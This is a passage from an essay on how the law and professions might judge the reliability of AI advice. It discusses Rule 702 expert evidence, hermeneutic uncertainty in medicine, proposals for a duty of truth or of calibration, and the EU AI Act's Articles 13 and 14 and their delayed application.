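Some lawyers already recommend Rule 702 as a guide for their own use of AI. Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) advises attorneys to evaluate a model's output as they would an opposing expert's opinion, checking that it has an adequate foundation and doesn't rest on say-so. Lawyers are trained to look for gaps like the one in *Joiner*, but they usually look for them in the other side's evidence and may be less thorough with an answer that helps their own case.

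Expert witnesses have a stronger incentive to check an AI's output than people who use AI advice outside court, where nobody has a judge's power to exclude unchecked advice. According to Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026), an expert in a lawsuit over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott had fed data into a set of algorithms and clicked "Go", which a federal court ruled in 2022 was not enough to satisfy Rule 702. The law firm Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) similarly warns that judges may exclude experts who can't explain how an AI tool reached its output.

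Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, object to relying on numbers, though they accept that a doctor can use a figure such as a 70 percent chance of a bacterial infection. They distinguish gaps in knowledge, which more information could fill, from *hermeneutic* uncertainty, where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. In their example, a patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to record the visit and whether to ask about abuse, given that disclosure could put the patient at risk. Delacroix and colleagues think a percentage would be the wrong kind of answer to these questions. An AI adviser could instead point out the pattern and suggest giving the patient more time to talk. Flynn (2025), in a summary also titled *Beyond Quantification*, offers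 the wording "Consider asking open-ended questions to understand the patient's circumstances."

No error rate can settle whether an adviser should raise the subject of abuse. But even a suggestion made without numbers can be wrong too often. If an adviser mentioned abuse in every consultation about headaches, doctors would soon ignore the suggestion, so someone should still count how often it proves useful.

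Delacroix and colleagues also want each profession to decide collectively how AI systems express uncertainty in its field. Doctors probably know better than software engineers which doubts matter in a consultation. But the firearms examiners' standard of "sufficient agreement" is a reason for caution about letting a profession set its own standard. The proposal partly allows for this by including ethicists and patient advocates in the medical groups. Researchers from outside the profession should also test the wording the groups choose.

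Wachter and colleagues want the law to require language model providers to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and to draw on sources that represent a variety of views. They worry about *careless speech*, their term for plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or bias. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and most of those apply only to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. The most promising precedent was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. In the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour reducing companies' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

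A duty on the company would answer the objection that a model can't be punished. But regulators would struggle to enforce a general duty of truth, because every model makes some mistakes and people disagree about what is true on many subjects. Expert witnesses in English courts promise only to give an honest opinion and state its limits, not to be right. A closer equivalent to this promise would be a duty on developers to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, which a regulator could test on questions with known answers. Wachter and colleagues write that language models have no internal conception of confidence, but the token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured suggest this is too pessimistic. A calibration duty would not cover questions without known answers or advice that misleads by leaving things out.

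### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act already contains versions of some of these rules. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and its high-risk category includes systems for decisions on employment, education, law enforcement and credit, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

*Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, how accurate it was in tests and by what measure, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover how it performs for the groups of people it is meant for. Judges in Wisconsin had little of this information about COMPAS.

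The article requires less than the court rules in other ways. Its list doesn't mention commercial interests or the range of expert opinion, and the information goes to the hospital rather than the patient. It is also unclear how detailed the accuracy figures must be. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the regulatory think tank CERRE, warns that general criteria are hard to make useful because the Act covers such varied systems and uses.

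*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on such systems. The power to override is essential, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Chanda's experiment knew the advice came from an AI system, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones.

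Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

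Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A frequently updated language model could lose the exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

The closest the Act comes to a rule on independent testing is the set of powers it gives the AI Office, an EU regulator. For the systems it supervises, the Office can order companies to provide access and explanations, and can appoint independent experts to help. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, these systems include those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would cover many of the best-known chatbots.

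Consumers get much less information than deployers. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. But a general chatbot may fall outside the high-risk rules if its provider doesn't intend it for medical use, even if patients rely on it. Someone who asks it about chest pain would then learn that it is an AI, but not how often it gets such questions wrong.
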